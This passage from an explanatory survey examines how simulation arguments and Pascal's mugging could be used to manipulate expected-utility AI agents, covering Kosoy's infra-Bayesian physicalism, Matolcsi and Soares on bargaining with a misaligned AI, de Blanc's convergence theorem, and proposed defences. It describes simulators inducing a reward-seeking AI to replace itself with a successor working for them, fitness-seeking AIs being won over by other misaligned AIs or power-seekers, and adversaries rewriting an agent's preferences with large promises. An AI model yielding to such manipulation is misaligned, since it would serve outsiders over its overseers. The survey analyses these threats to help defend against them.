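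Two participants in a discussion of Xu's post considered whether judging policies by their consequences is enough. An "updateless" agent does this by picking the policy with the best results overall, counting every place where a copy carries it out, without first using its observations to work out which copy it probably is. One participant thought any such approach was safe, because simulations may contain most instances of the agent's experiences without containing most of what it values. The other questioned whether this holds in general, but thought it was roughly true of updateless agents. They described infra-Bayesian physicalism as a precise version of the idea that takes more care over what the utility function applies to.

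Kosoy developed that theory with Alexander Appel. As she explains to Filan, each hypothesis describes the whole world from a bird's-eye view. The agent looks through that world for places where its own program is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the program receives there. Ordinary hypotheses then no longer need long bridge rules, so the simulators lose their main advantage. The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with uncertainty that the agent can't express as a single set of probabilities. The agent considers a range of such sets and chooses the policy whose worst expected utility within that range is highest.

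Kosoy conjectures that agents of this kind in the same universe would come to agree. If so, an AI would not conclude that it is in a simulation when its builders, with the same evidence, should not. This would also help a predictor. But judging policies by their consequences protects only an agent that already knows which consequences it values, so it doesn't defend against the attack on value learning.

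### Agents that care only about their own experience

An agent that cares only about its own experience can have as much at stake in a small simulation as in base reality, as Dr. Evil did. If there are 999 copies and all face the same treatment as the original, the simulation hypothesis gets 999 times the weight of base reality.

Suppose the agent values only a reward signal, a number it receives after it acts. The simulators can raise the stakes by writing a larger number, which takes almost no extra resources.

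In Kosoy's example, the simulators make something wonderful happen if the simulated AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible happen if it doesn't. The real AI expects the same consequences, so it replaces itself. The reward never comes, but by then its successor is already working for the simulators. Filan suggests a version in which the AI expects a terrible outcome if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never tests the prediction or discovers the trick.

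An agent like this weights the hypothesis correctly by its own standards and still does what the simulators want. More ordinary adversaries could exploit the same weakness. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AIs that seek things such as reward or deployment. These AIs are often satisfied with so little that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could win them over. They might even respond to incentives from outsiders who have not infiltrated the AI project.

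Selfish people have a similar problem. Matolcsi suggests that they should help humanity keep control of its future, bargain for a share of the resulting wealth, and perhaps spend some of it on happy simulations of their earlier selves. This would give them a reason to care about base reality, since what happens there would determine how many of these simulations exist. But that reason applies only to people who count the simulations' experiences as their own.

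### Simulators who offer rewards

Even an altruistic agent can have a lot at stake in a simulation if the simulators promise to reward it outside. In the earlier example, the agent had a credence of 0.999 in the simulation, and the stakes in base reality were 1,000,000. If s is the stakes in the simulation, the simulation hypothesis wins when

0.999 × s > 0.001 × 1,000,000

so s must be above about 1,001. That is only a thousandth of the stakes in base reality. But if the credence of 0.999 comes from 999 copies and the simulators reward every one of them, the total bill is about a million units, as much as the original controls. The weighting doesn't stop the simulators from buying the decision, but it makes them pay the full price.

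Simulators with a huge universe might have the resources to do that. Matolcsi accepts in a footnote that pleasing them could then matter more than making the right decision in a small base reality. He replies that the right decision would matter even more if the agent were itself in the huge outer universe. Suppose the simulators raise the stakes to 2,000, which contributes 1,998 to the sum and exceeds base reality's 1,000. Now suppose that a thousandth of the agent's credence in base reality goes to a huge universe where the stakes are 10^10. That adds 0.000001 × 10^10 = 10,000 to base reality's side, which then outweighs the simulation's 1,998.

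The reply therefore works only if the agent assigns some probability to facing the same decision in the huge universe. If a universe that size could never contain a situation like the agent's, its size increases the reward the simulators can offer but not the stakes in base reality.

Matolcsi had leaned the other way a few weeks before. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), he considered the argument that we should act as if we were in base reality because more depends on us there. He noted that this reverses Pascal's Wager, because people should ignore a creator who very probably exists instead of obeying one who may well not. He didn't quite accept the argument, because he thought most of the expected value might come from simulators giving us a tiny slice of a vastly larger universe. But he had no clear idea what they would want in return, so he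 doubted that the possibility should change what people do.

His main proposal in that post makes humans the simulators. Suppose humanity one day builds a superintelligence that shares its goals. Humans settle a large part of the universe, then simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. If an AI with other goals takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators check whether it leaves the humans alive and alters its own code so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. They give it ten real planets if it complies, and at most a server to run on if it refuses.

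Suppose an AI has really taken over the Earth and wants as many paperclips as possible. If it spares the humans, it loses one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in the simulation. If its credence in the simulation is p, it should spare them when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above one in eleven. In base reality the AI controls a whole universe, but this choice puts only one planet at stake. Simulators therefore have to match only what an agent gives up by making the particular concession they want, not everything it controls.

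The AI might lose more than one planet by leaving the Earth habitable, because doing so could delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Competition from aliens might raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. He thinks future humans could still offer more than that.

The AI researcher Nate Soares had already argued against such schemes, and he and Matolcsi debated this one in the comments. Soares thought the simulations made no difference. He argued that an AI that cares about the outside world would consider how many planets it will gain in total, not how many copies of it exist. An AI that cares about its own experiences would see the scheme as a threat, which he thought a sane agent would ignore. Matolcsi denied that it was a threat, because he wanted even an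 uncooperative AI to be better off for having existed. He agreed that the number of copies wouldn't matter to an ideal maximiser of expected utility, but he wasn't confident that the first AI to take over would be one.

They also disagreed about whether any civilisation would have enough resources to make the trade. Soares assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events divide the world into branches. If humanity's survival would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, it survives in only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22. Those survivors would struggle to buy even a single star for all the others. Matolcsi replied that the resources could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Another commenter argued that chance events affect who is born, so if a single researcher's existence changes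 the odds of success by even one in ten billion, survival can't be as rare as Soares's figure suggests. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago. But he thought that survivors in such distant branches would care less about us and would have many more lost civilisations to rescue.

Another commenter thought that the AI could retaliate after winning by simulating young AIs that are free to pursue their goals, so that its younger self would doubt that humans were running the simulation. Suppose humans win in 1% of cases and run a million simulations each time. If the AI wins in the other 99% and runs only about 100,000 each time, humans would be running roughly a tenth of the total. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations, and that humans who want to save the Earth would give up much more for it than an AI that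 values every planet equally.

Soares later withdrew one of his objections. He had argued that the simulators couldn't tell which AIs really exist, so they would waste most of their rewards on imaginary ones. While he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet on the question, Matolcsi persuaded him that this didn't matter. Soares accepted that an AI should be willing to take the deal if the simulations are convincing and it can't tell whether it is in one. But he still thought that aliens with purposes of their own were the more likely buyers, and that what they did with us would probably be strange rather than nice.

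Their dispute ended up mostly about who would pay and how much. An agent that weights by stakes should respond to a credible offer for the same reason it should respond to any other opportunity. Matolcsi says that, despite his title, the plan involves no clever trick, because humans in luckier worlds would really pay. An adversary who can make the same offer believable can get the concession without paying.

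### Small stakes repeated many times

Simulators can also affect a decision without offering anything. Brian Tomasik, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued this in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), responding to people who think the far future is so large that the short-term effects of our actions hardly matter. An attempt to influence the far future succeeds only if there is one, and most simulations probably stop long before then. But relieving suffering today does some good in base reality and in every simulation detailed enough to include the sufferers.

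Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and N the average amount in a civilisation's far future. Suppose that civilisations spend a fraction F of N on simulating planets that are about to colonise space. For each real planet, there are then N × F/E simulated ones. Helping in the near term is worth E on each of them, so its total value is

S = E + N × F

Trying to influence the far future pays off only on the real planet. Let T be how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, and let D be a discount for how hard it is to influence the future reliably. The value is then

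L = N × T × D

and the ratio of the two is

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik guesses that T is 10^4, D is 10^−3 and F is 10^−6, and suggests that E/N might be below 10^−30. The ratio is then about 10^7, so trying to influence the far future is still ten million times better. But without simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10^31. He gets the same formula whether the agent reasons as one copy of itself or as all its copies.

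This limits the protection an agent gets from the size of base reality. A future ten times as large raises the stakes there tenfold, but it also has the resources to run ten times as many simulations. The ratio can't exceed T × D/F however large N is, so a large real future isn't enough to make the simulation hypothesis negligible.

Tomasik illustrates the opposing view by quoting Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. On Tomasik's reasoning, you should also consider what all the patients could achieve by doing something useful even in an institution.

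The argument doesn't require simulations to be almost certain. If there is a 1% chance that F is about one in a million, and otherwise there are no simulations, the ratio rises from about 10^7 to about 10^9, which is still far below 10^31. The estimate depends much more on F, which Tomasik thinks could be close to 1 or below 10^−15. With his other guesses unchanged, the ratio would be about 10 if F were close to 1, and more than 10^16 if F were below 10^−15.

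Some simulations might last long enough to have far futures of their own. Tomasik replies that a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can support, and would probably use only a small part of its computing power for such simulations, perhaps a hundredth. The real far futures that our choices affect should therefore be larger in total than the simulated ones. The same limit applies to short simulations, so near-term help can be the better choice only because we can be much more confident that it works.

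## Pascal's mugging: exploiting the weighting with an enormous promise

Simulators need resources to reward an agent for its choice, but a stranger who only makes a promise needs none. The stranger can therefore raise the stakes as high as they like, and the agent's only defence is to disbelieve them. In Pascal's mugging, disbelief doesn't seem to be enough. The name comes from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God, but the mugging works with finite rewards.

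### Why the number outgrows the prior

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. If refused, the stranger will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
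- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3^(3^(3^…)), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

To get 3↑↑↑↑3, we start with 3 and build a power tower of that many threes, then a tower with as many threes as the result, and so on for about 3↑↑↑3 steps.

A very short program can compute this number. It needs only one more level of repetition than a program for 3↑↑↑3. If the extra level takes 10 bits, the universal prior makes the larger threat about a thousand times less probable than the smaller one, but the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. The prior also doesn't penalize the computing power needed to simulate so many people.

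The rest of the stranger's story does take many bits. Our world has to be a simulation run by someone who can simulate any finite machine, and the stranger has to be in contact with that person. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the threat far less probable than the short English phrase suggests. But the penalty is the same however many victims the stranger names. Suppose it reduces the probability to a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1. If we write 3↑↑↑↑3 as a power of 3, multiplying by that probability reduces the exponent by a few million. The exponent is a tower of 3s so tall that this hardly changes it, and the product is still enormous.

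Yudkowsky considers giving less probability to hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. This would stop the mugging, but he doubts that such hypotheses are really less likely. The penalty would also favour the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because that universe takes less computation than one with real galaxies. He leaves the problem open.

A common reply to Pascal's Wager is that there are many possible gods, some of whom reward only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Finite amounts have to cancel exactly. If paying is more likely to save the people than to kill them by one part in 10^100, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything on Earth. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* saw no reason to expect even a tiny difference. Typing QWERTYUIOP might also cause a catastrophe in some world outside ours, the commenter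 wrote, but nobody avoids typing it. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the stranger's threat is at least slight evidence. (The next section considers whether that is true of someone who gains from being believed.)

Yudkowsky worried mainly about an AI that used an approximation of the universal prior. A person would laugh at the stranger even without being able to say what was wrong with the argument, but the AI would follow the calculation, so a philosopher could take control of it as a joke.

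### Pascal hands over his wallet

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into a promise and gave the victim specific numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun offers, in exchange for Pascal's wallet, to return tomorrow with twice its value, then with ten times its value. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value. Pascal refuses again because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger has 20,000.

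So far, Pascal's credence has fallen as the offers have grown. The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" with magical powers to provide any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion (10^−15). His credence that the mugger both has them and will use them to keep any promise made that night is one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16).

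For Pascal, the 10 livres are worth one happy day, which the mugger calls one unit of utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair deal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18, and Pascal's expected gain is

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

In the earlier condition for a planted hypothesis to succeed, c × s is about 100 and (1 − c) × D is about 1. Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the powers are finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

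Magic matters because it removes the obvious limit on what the mugger can deliver. A man with 100 livres may well not have 20,000, but someone who can conjure 10^16 happy days can perhaps conjure 10^18. Pascal also commits himself to one credence for every possible promise before he hears the offer, and several of his defenders think this was a mistake.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

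1. Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep the promise is above zero.
2. As the promise grows, his credence falls slowly enough that the product of the two has no upper limit.
3. His utility has no upper limit either, so the mugger can always promise more of it.
4. He should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Together they imply that, whatever price the mugger asks, some promise is large enough that Pascal should pay it.

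An agent could reject the first premise by giving the mugger's claim a credence of exactly zero. But then ordinary updating could never raise that credence, even if the mugger performed miracles in front of the agent. Nicolausian discounting instead rejects the fourth premise, because it leaves the agent's credence unchanged but treats probabilities below a threshold as zero when calculating expected utility.

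The leverage penalty rejects the second. So does the view that larger promises are more likely to be lies, if their probability falls fast enough. In Hiller and Hasan (2023), *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Pascal suggests that his credence in a promise of x happy days is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Multiplying this credence by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth the wallet. The credence falls a little more slowly than the promise grows, but the product still stays below that limit. The mugger in the dialogue responds by announcing that 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same x days, which makes Pascal's expected gain infinite. Pascal switches to a credence that falls much faster, with 2^x in place of x, and the mugger complains that Pascal has no independent reason to prefer the new function to the old one.

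An agent with bounded utility rejects the third premise. Bostrom's Pascal accepts it because he values happy days in proportion to their number, so 2,000 are exactly twice as good as 1,000. An agent that valued each extra day less than the last could still be vulnerable to the mugging if the total value had no upper limit and the mugger could promise enough days.

### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc had discussed a version of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006. The following year he proved that an agent with a sufficiently open mind and no limit on its utility can't calculate expected utilities at all. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an unknown environment that turns each whole number the agent puts in into another whole number. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is thinking of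 trying a new one, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast. Some computable function of a program's number in a list of all programs is always positive and never exceeds the probability of the hypothesis that the program describes.
- The utility of the output can be arbitrarily large in size, whether positive or negative, and some unbounded computable function never exceeds that size.

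The expected utility of trying k is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability times the utility of the output it predicts. By the theorem, this sum doesn't converge.

The proof numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defines B(j) as the largest output that any program numbered up to j gives for the input k. B exceeds every computable function F infinitely often. If it exceeded some F only finitely often, we could add a constant to F to get a computable function G that is greater than B everywhere. We could then write a program that finds its own number, n, and outputs G(n). But B(n) is at least the output of program n, which is G(n), so G is not greater than B at n, a contradiction.

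Next, we turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with all the results so far, and for k it predicts an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. A computer can find such an output by searching, because the utilities are unbounded. The conversion follows a fixed procedure, so we can compute a minimum probability for each hypothesis.

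Let q(j) be a computable function that is at least 1 divided by that minimum, for every program up to number j. B exceeds q infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility of at least 1 divided by their probability. Each adds a term of at least 1 to the sum. An infinite sum can converge to a finite value only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this sum doesn't converge.

Bounded utilities always give a finite sum, so if the utility function is computable, the expected utilities converge if and only if it is bounded. Slightly reducing the probability of complicated hypotheses doesn't help, because B eventually exceeds the reciprocal of any computable penalty that depends only on the program.

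*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a perception after each action. The agent compares policies, which specify an action after every possible history. If its utility depends on its perceptions and a computer can find histories with arbitrarily high utility, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined, and the agent has no basis for choosing between policies.

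De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares this to caring about how one perceives one's family instead of caring about the family. An agent that cares about the world itself escapes the theorem as he states it, though he thinks a similar argument might apply to some of these agents. He says an agent could also escape by considering fewer hypotheses, having a utility function that no computer can calculate, or having bounded utility, which might be the simplest option.

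Even an agent with well-defined expected utilities may have no best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents with general utility functions, and requires those functions to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Without continuity, an agent that should eventually take some action may always do better by waiting one more step.

For an agent that meets de Blanc's assumptions, acts therefore have no expected utility even before any adversary speaks. The agent's sum already includes hypotheses in which a stranger keeps an enormous promise, along with infinitely many in which even more is at stake. Without expected utilities to compare, the agent can't conclude that paying the mugger is better than refusing. The earlier standards of protection don't apply to it either, because they measure losses in expected utility.

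In practice, an agent would have to limit the hypotheses it considers, perhaps to programs up to a certain length. Its answer would then be finite, but the hypotheses closest to the cutoff might contribute the most, so a slightly different cutoff could reverse the decision. This gives an adversary a reason to make a promise, since the promise can make the agent consider a hypothesis it would otherwise never have reached.

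### Repeated offers

An adversary who succeeds once can come back. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), applies this to AI systems that maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent refuses to do X because the result would have a utility of −1,000. An adversary promises a reward of utility R for doing it, and the agent's credence in the promise is p. The expected utility of doing X becomes

p × R − 1,000

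If p is 10^−12, any reward above 10^15 makes this positive. The adversary never has to deliver the reward, so it can promise a larger one as easily as a smaller one.

The same method works for any two options. If the agent prefers A to B, the adversary promises a reward for choosing B that is greater than the difference in utility divided by p. Razdan concludes that the adversary can put the agent's options in any order, which amounts to replacing its utility function. The thesis *An offer you can't refuse* (2017) had already argued that standard decision theory leaves agents open to this manipulation. If two adversaries want different things and seem equally credible, the agent obeys whichever promises the larger reward, and each can raise its promise without giving anything up.

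A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued against taking such threats seriously, since doing so would let anyone "yank my chain" with a few unfounded claims about big enough numbers. Once word got around, the commenter said, no acceptable outcomes would be left.

It is harder to explain what is wrong from the victim's point of view. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the wonderful deal he has made. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is targeting people with unbounded utility functions, and that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal says this is good news, because he can expect even more utility.

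If Pascal accepted a thousand such offers, each on the terms in Bostrom's dialogue, his expected gain would be 99,000 units. But the chance that at least one of the muggers would keep his promise is at most about one in ten trillion, so Pascal would almost certainly just end up 1,000 units poorer. He thinks each trade is worth making, and his loss is not quite certain, whereas the victim of a money pump is certain to end up worse off after a series of trades.

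Handing over the wallet may not count as a loss when measured by the credences Pascal would have had without the attack. Before he met the mugger, he might already have agreed that a 10^−16 chance of 10^18 happy days was worth a wallet. Measuring losses this way can detect an adversary who distorts the agent's credences, but it can miss one who exploits credences and values the agent already has.

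Arnauld suggests planning ahead. This changes nothing if Pascal expects to update his credences correctly, because any offer that will look good tomorrow also looks good today, given that he receives it. Arnauld then points out that Pascal may misjudge such tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. His guesses are then worthless, and the average chance is about 5 × 10^−17 whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a reward that makes the expected return look like 1.5 units:

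| Pascal's estimate | Promised happy days | Expected return at the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 |

The wallet is worth one unit, so Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers he trusts more and pay the ones he trusts less. An unusually low estimate of a mugger's trustworthiness is more likely to be too low, and the mugger has already promised more to make up for it.

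Pascal objects that if his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his original credence. Arnauld replies that in real life the estimates carry some information, so Pascal has to use them even though he may make mistakes, which tend to make unlikely outcomes seem more probable than they are. If Pascal is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low, his average estimate will be 3.7 times the true probability. He should therefore discount many offers, but only by a finite factor, so a large enough promise will still persuade him.

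Russell adds that the same errors matter even when nobody is lying. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project to build magical machines. If the donors overestimate a tiny chance that the machines will work, they may wrongly calculate that the project is the better choice.

### What an extreme outcome does to a limited mind

A real decision-maker can consider only a few of the possible outcomes. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) ask which ones it should consider. One method is to sample outcomes in proportion to their probability. In their example, someone is offered a game of Russian roulette with a six-round revolver, where the thrill of surviving is worth 1 unit and dying is worth −10^9. With this method, they would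 need 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of refusing. If an equally bad disaster had a one-in-a-million chance, they would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of considering it.

They propose utility-weighted sampling instead, which applies stakes-weighting to attention. The chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to its probability times its extremity. In a choice between two acts, extremity is the size of the difference in utility between them. With this method, a single sample is enough to reject Russian roulette more than 99.99% of the time, and it brings the one-in-a-million disaster to mind more than 99.8% of the time.

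Extreme outcomes then come to mind too often, so the method gives each one less weight when it averages the samples. For a choice between two acts, the method reduces to imagining a few events, counting how many favour each act, and choosing the act with the higher count.

Lieder and colleagues tested a prediction of the model by asking 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. They excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The rest tended to overestimate the frequency of events they considered extreme (the rank correlation was 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. The correlation fits the model, but it doesn't show that people use this sampling method.

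An adversary can use an extreme outcome to capture an agent's attention. In Bostrom's dialogue, the promise has a weight of about 100 and the loss of the wallet about 1. If Pascal used utility-weighted sampling, the promise would come to mind about 99% of the time. He would nearly always pay, as he would if he calculated the expected utilities exactly.

The adversary can also succeed with offers that an exact calculation would reject. Suppose the promise is worth only half a unit in expectation and the wallet is worth one. An exact maximiser always refuses, but someone who imagines a single outcome thinks of the promise one time in three, and then pays. The adversary can keep asking, and needs three attempts on average to get the wallet.

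Someone who wants only to disrupt the agent's decisions can make two claims that cancel out. Suppose ordinary considerations favour one act by 1 unit, and the adversary adds two claims, each worth 100 units in expectation, that favour opposite acts. An exact maximiser isn't affected. But an agent that takes only a few samples now chooses almost at random, because the ordinary considerations come up only once in 201 samples on average.

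More samples reduce both problems but take time, which sampling was meant to save. An agent could also check where an outcome came from before including it among those it might sample. The model's advantage depends on the extreme outcomes being real possibilities with roughly the right probabilities, which someone considering a motorcycle ride can reasonably assume but someone listening to a mugger can't.

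### The reply that Pascal should pay

Some would say that Pascal made the right choice. He values happy days without limit, he thinks there is a small chance that the mugger is honest, and the expected gain is far greater than the value of his wallet. Even if he gets nothing back, the bet was a good one. Most people's discomfort with his choice may just reflect how badly we grasp very large and very small numbers.

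Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. Wilkinson argues that people who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs. Suppose someone who is sure of a modest good can repeatedly multiply its value by a thousand, each time reducing the chance of getting it by one percent of what it was. Every trade looks excellent, but after about 3,700 of them the chance has fallen to 10^−16. To avoid such a tiny chance, the person has to refuse one of the trades. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, including those in ancient Egypt.

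This supports taking some long shots, but not necessarily the mugger's. If Pascal takes a 10^−16 chance seriously, he should also consider whether the 10 livres could buy a better chance of an enormous benefit. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who exploits this reasoning. Instead of promising magic, the mugger cites research on threats to humanity's survival and on how much good the long-term future could contain. The victim, a descendant of Pascal who also maximises expected utility, can't dismiss this promise as easily as one from the Seventh Dimension.

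The argument also doesn't limit what the mugger can demand. A larger promise would justify giving up a house or harming someone, so anyone who accepts the argument because a wallet is a small loss hasn't accepted everything it implies. And if Pascal considers every computable hypothesis and meets de Blanc's other conditions, the calculation that gives an expected gain of 99 units leaves out nearly all of those hypotheses. To conclude that paying is the best choice, he has to explain why he included the mugger's hypothesis but not the others.

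## Treating the claim as a move by someone who gains from it

The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue insists that his word is at least slight evidence for what he claims. Pascal doesn't dispute this, but he could. A statement is evidence for what it asserts only if people are more likely to make it when it is true, and the mugger gains from being believed whether or not his claim is true.

### Why a bigger promise can be worse evidence

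Let t(N) be the probability that a stranger who can and will deliver N would promise exactly that amount, and f(N) the probability that a liar would. Then

odds of honesty after the promise = odds before × t(N) / f(N)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. An honest person can promise only what they have, but a liar can promise any amount and has a reason to exaggerate, because large promises are more tempting. Suppose one stranger in ten is honest. Honest strangers promise 20 livres nine times out of ten and 20,000 livres otherwise, and liars do the reverse.

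| Promise | Likelihood ratio | Pascal's credence | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 livres | 9 | 1/2 | 10 livres |
| 20,000 livres | 1/9 | 1/82 | about 244 livres |

The larger promise is evidence against the stranger's honesty, and it lowers Pascal's credence from one in ten to one in 82. It is still the better bet because, compared with the smaller promise, the prize is a thousand times as large and the credence is only 41 times lower.

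Hiller and Hasan point out that the request itself is also evidence about the mugger's powers. Someone who can conjure up any amount of money has little need for Pascal's wallet. If such a being has a one-in-a-billion chance of asking for it, and an ordinary stranger has a one-in-10,000 chance, the request should cut Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers by a factor of 100,000, from 10^−15 to 10^−20. Bostrom's mugger explains that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, but a liar could make that up just as easily.

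A number can be good evidence for a claim when a liar wouldn't know it. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* describes a hypothetical case in which some simple way of simulating people produces one particular number of them. A stranger who named that number would deserve more belief, because it would work like a password. The numbers in Pascal's mugging don't work this way, since anyone can name them.

### Rival explanations for extraordinary reports

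The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked out how far extraordinary testimony should move someone who suspects deception. His example, in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of his probability textbook, is a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. She had a one in five chance of guessing each card by luck, so over 37,100 trials luck would give about 7,420 correct guesses, plus or minus 77. The experimenters reported 9,410.

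If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the report would establish telepathy. It is about 10^136 times more probable if Stewart had a telepathic success rate of 25.36% than if she was guessing. That ratio would easily overcome Jaynes's prior credence in telepathy, which he put at 10^−10.

But there are other ways to get the same report. The experimenters may have made mistakes in their records or left out her bad days, she may have used a small mirror, or someone may have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these deception, whether or not anyone intended it. A deception hypothesis can predict the report about as well as telepathy does, so the report rules out luck and leaves the ratio between telepathy and deception where it was. If deception had a prior probability of one in 1,000, the credence in telepathy rises to about

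10^−10 / 10^−3 = 10^−7

and stays there, however impressive the reported score. Most of the credence that luck loses goes to deception. Jaynes notes that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had seen this long before, and had gone further: people who tell of miracles can reduce belief in them. In terms of the ratio above, this happens when t(N) is smaller than f(N).

The same reasoning can lead people to reject the truth. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and changed their minds only after French scientists studied the fragments of a fall in 1803. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst applied a method of analysing signals that improved results by several orders of magnitude, and at first other researchers didn't believe them. Jaynes thought they would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once. He and Bretthorst won the doubters over by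 giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on their own data. Pascal could similarly ask to see a small miracle of his own choosing before he pays.

Suspicion of the speaker helps less against a mugger who doesn't ask for trust. Balfour describes one who cites research on threats to humanity's survival and relies on facts that the victim can look up.

### How fast the credence has to fall

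These considerations lower Pascal's credence, but the mugger can respond by raising the promise. If suspicion lowers the credence from 10^−16 to 10^−25, an offer of 10^27 happy days is worth 100 units again. Pascal is safe only if his credence falls at least in proportion to the promise, so that the product of the two has an upper limit, and that limit is lower than the price.

The mugger's motive doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a liar promises 10^k happy days with probability 1/2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an honest Operator does so with probability 2/3^k. The likelihood ratio in favor of the Operator is then 2 × (2/3)^k. Each extra zero reduces this ratio by a third but multiplies the prize by ten, so the expected return rises nearly sevenfold. To keep the return level, the Operator's probability would have to fall by a factor of 20 with each zero, because the liar's halves while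 the prize grows tenfold. Whether it falls that fast depends on how rare the power to deliver such prizes is, and Pascal can learn little about that from knowing why people lie.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* tried to make the requirement a rule of rationality. Under the proposed "Anti-Mugging Axiom", credence times utility must have an upper limit across all possible events, given what the agent knows. Another commenter asked how high the limit would be. A limit worth twenty happy years would let a mugger take nearly everything the agent owns. A third objected that each new statement changes what the agent knows, so the limit could rise with every promise. A single limit for all states of knowledge would prevent that, but then an agent with unbounded utility could not believe in a large enough benefit, even if it were real and the evidence for it were overwhelming.

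### Possible rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can refuse without a special rule. In their dialogue, a stranger asks what the mugger's companions might do. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the offer down. Pascal finds this no less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to one remote possibility without mentioning its opposite.

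They conclude that Pascal may ignore a remote possibility only if an equal and opposite one cancels it. His wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he gives it up, but it is just as likely to land in his own sink if he keeps it. A car journey is slightly more likely to harm the climate than to help it, so that small risk still counts. The mugger also can't divide the chance of knocking Pascal out into separate chances for each quadrillionth of a second and tell him to ignore each one, because stepping back reduces them all.

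The symmetry also fails when experience gives more evidence for one side. *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* gives the example of a robber with a gun. Handing over the money probably makes a shooting less likely, although the robber could conceivably shoot only people who pay. A patient mugger could create a similar imbalance by first keeping a few small promises.

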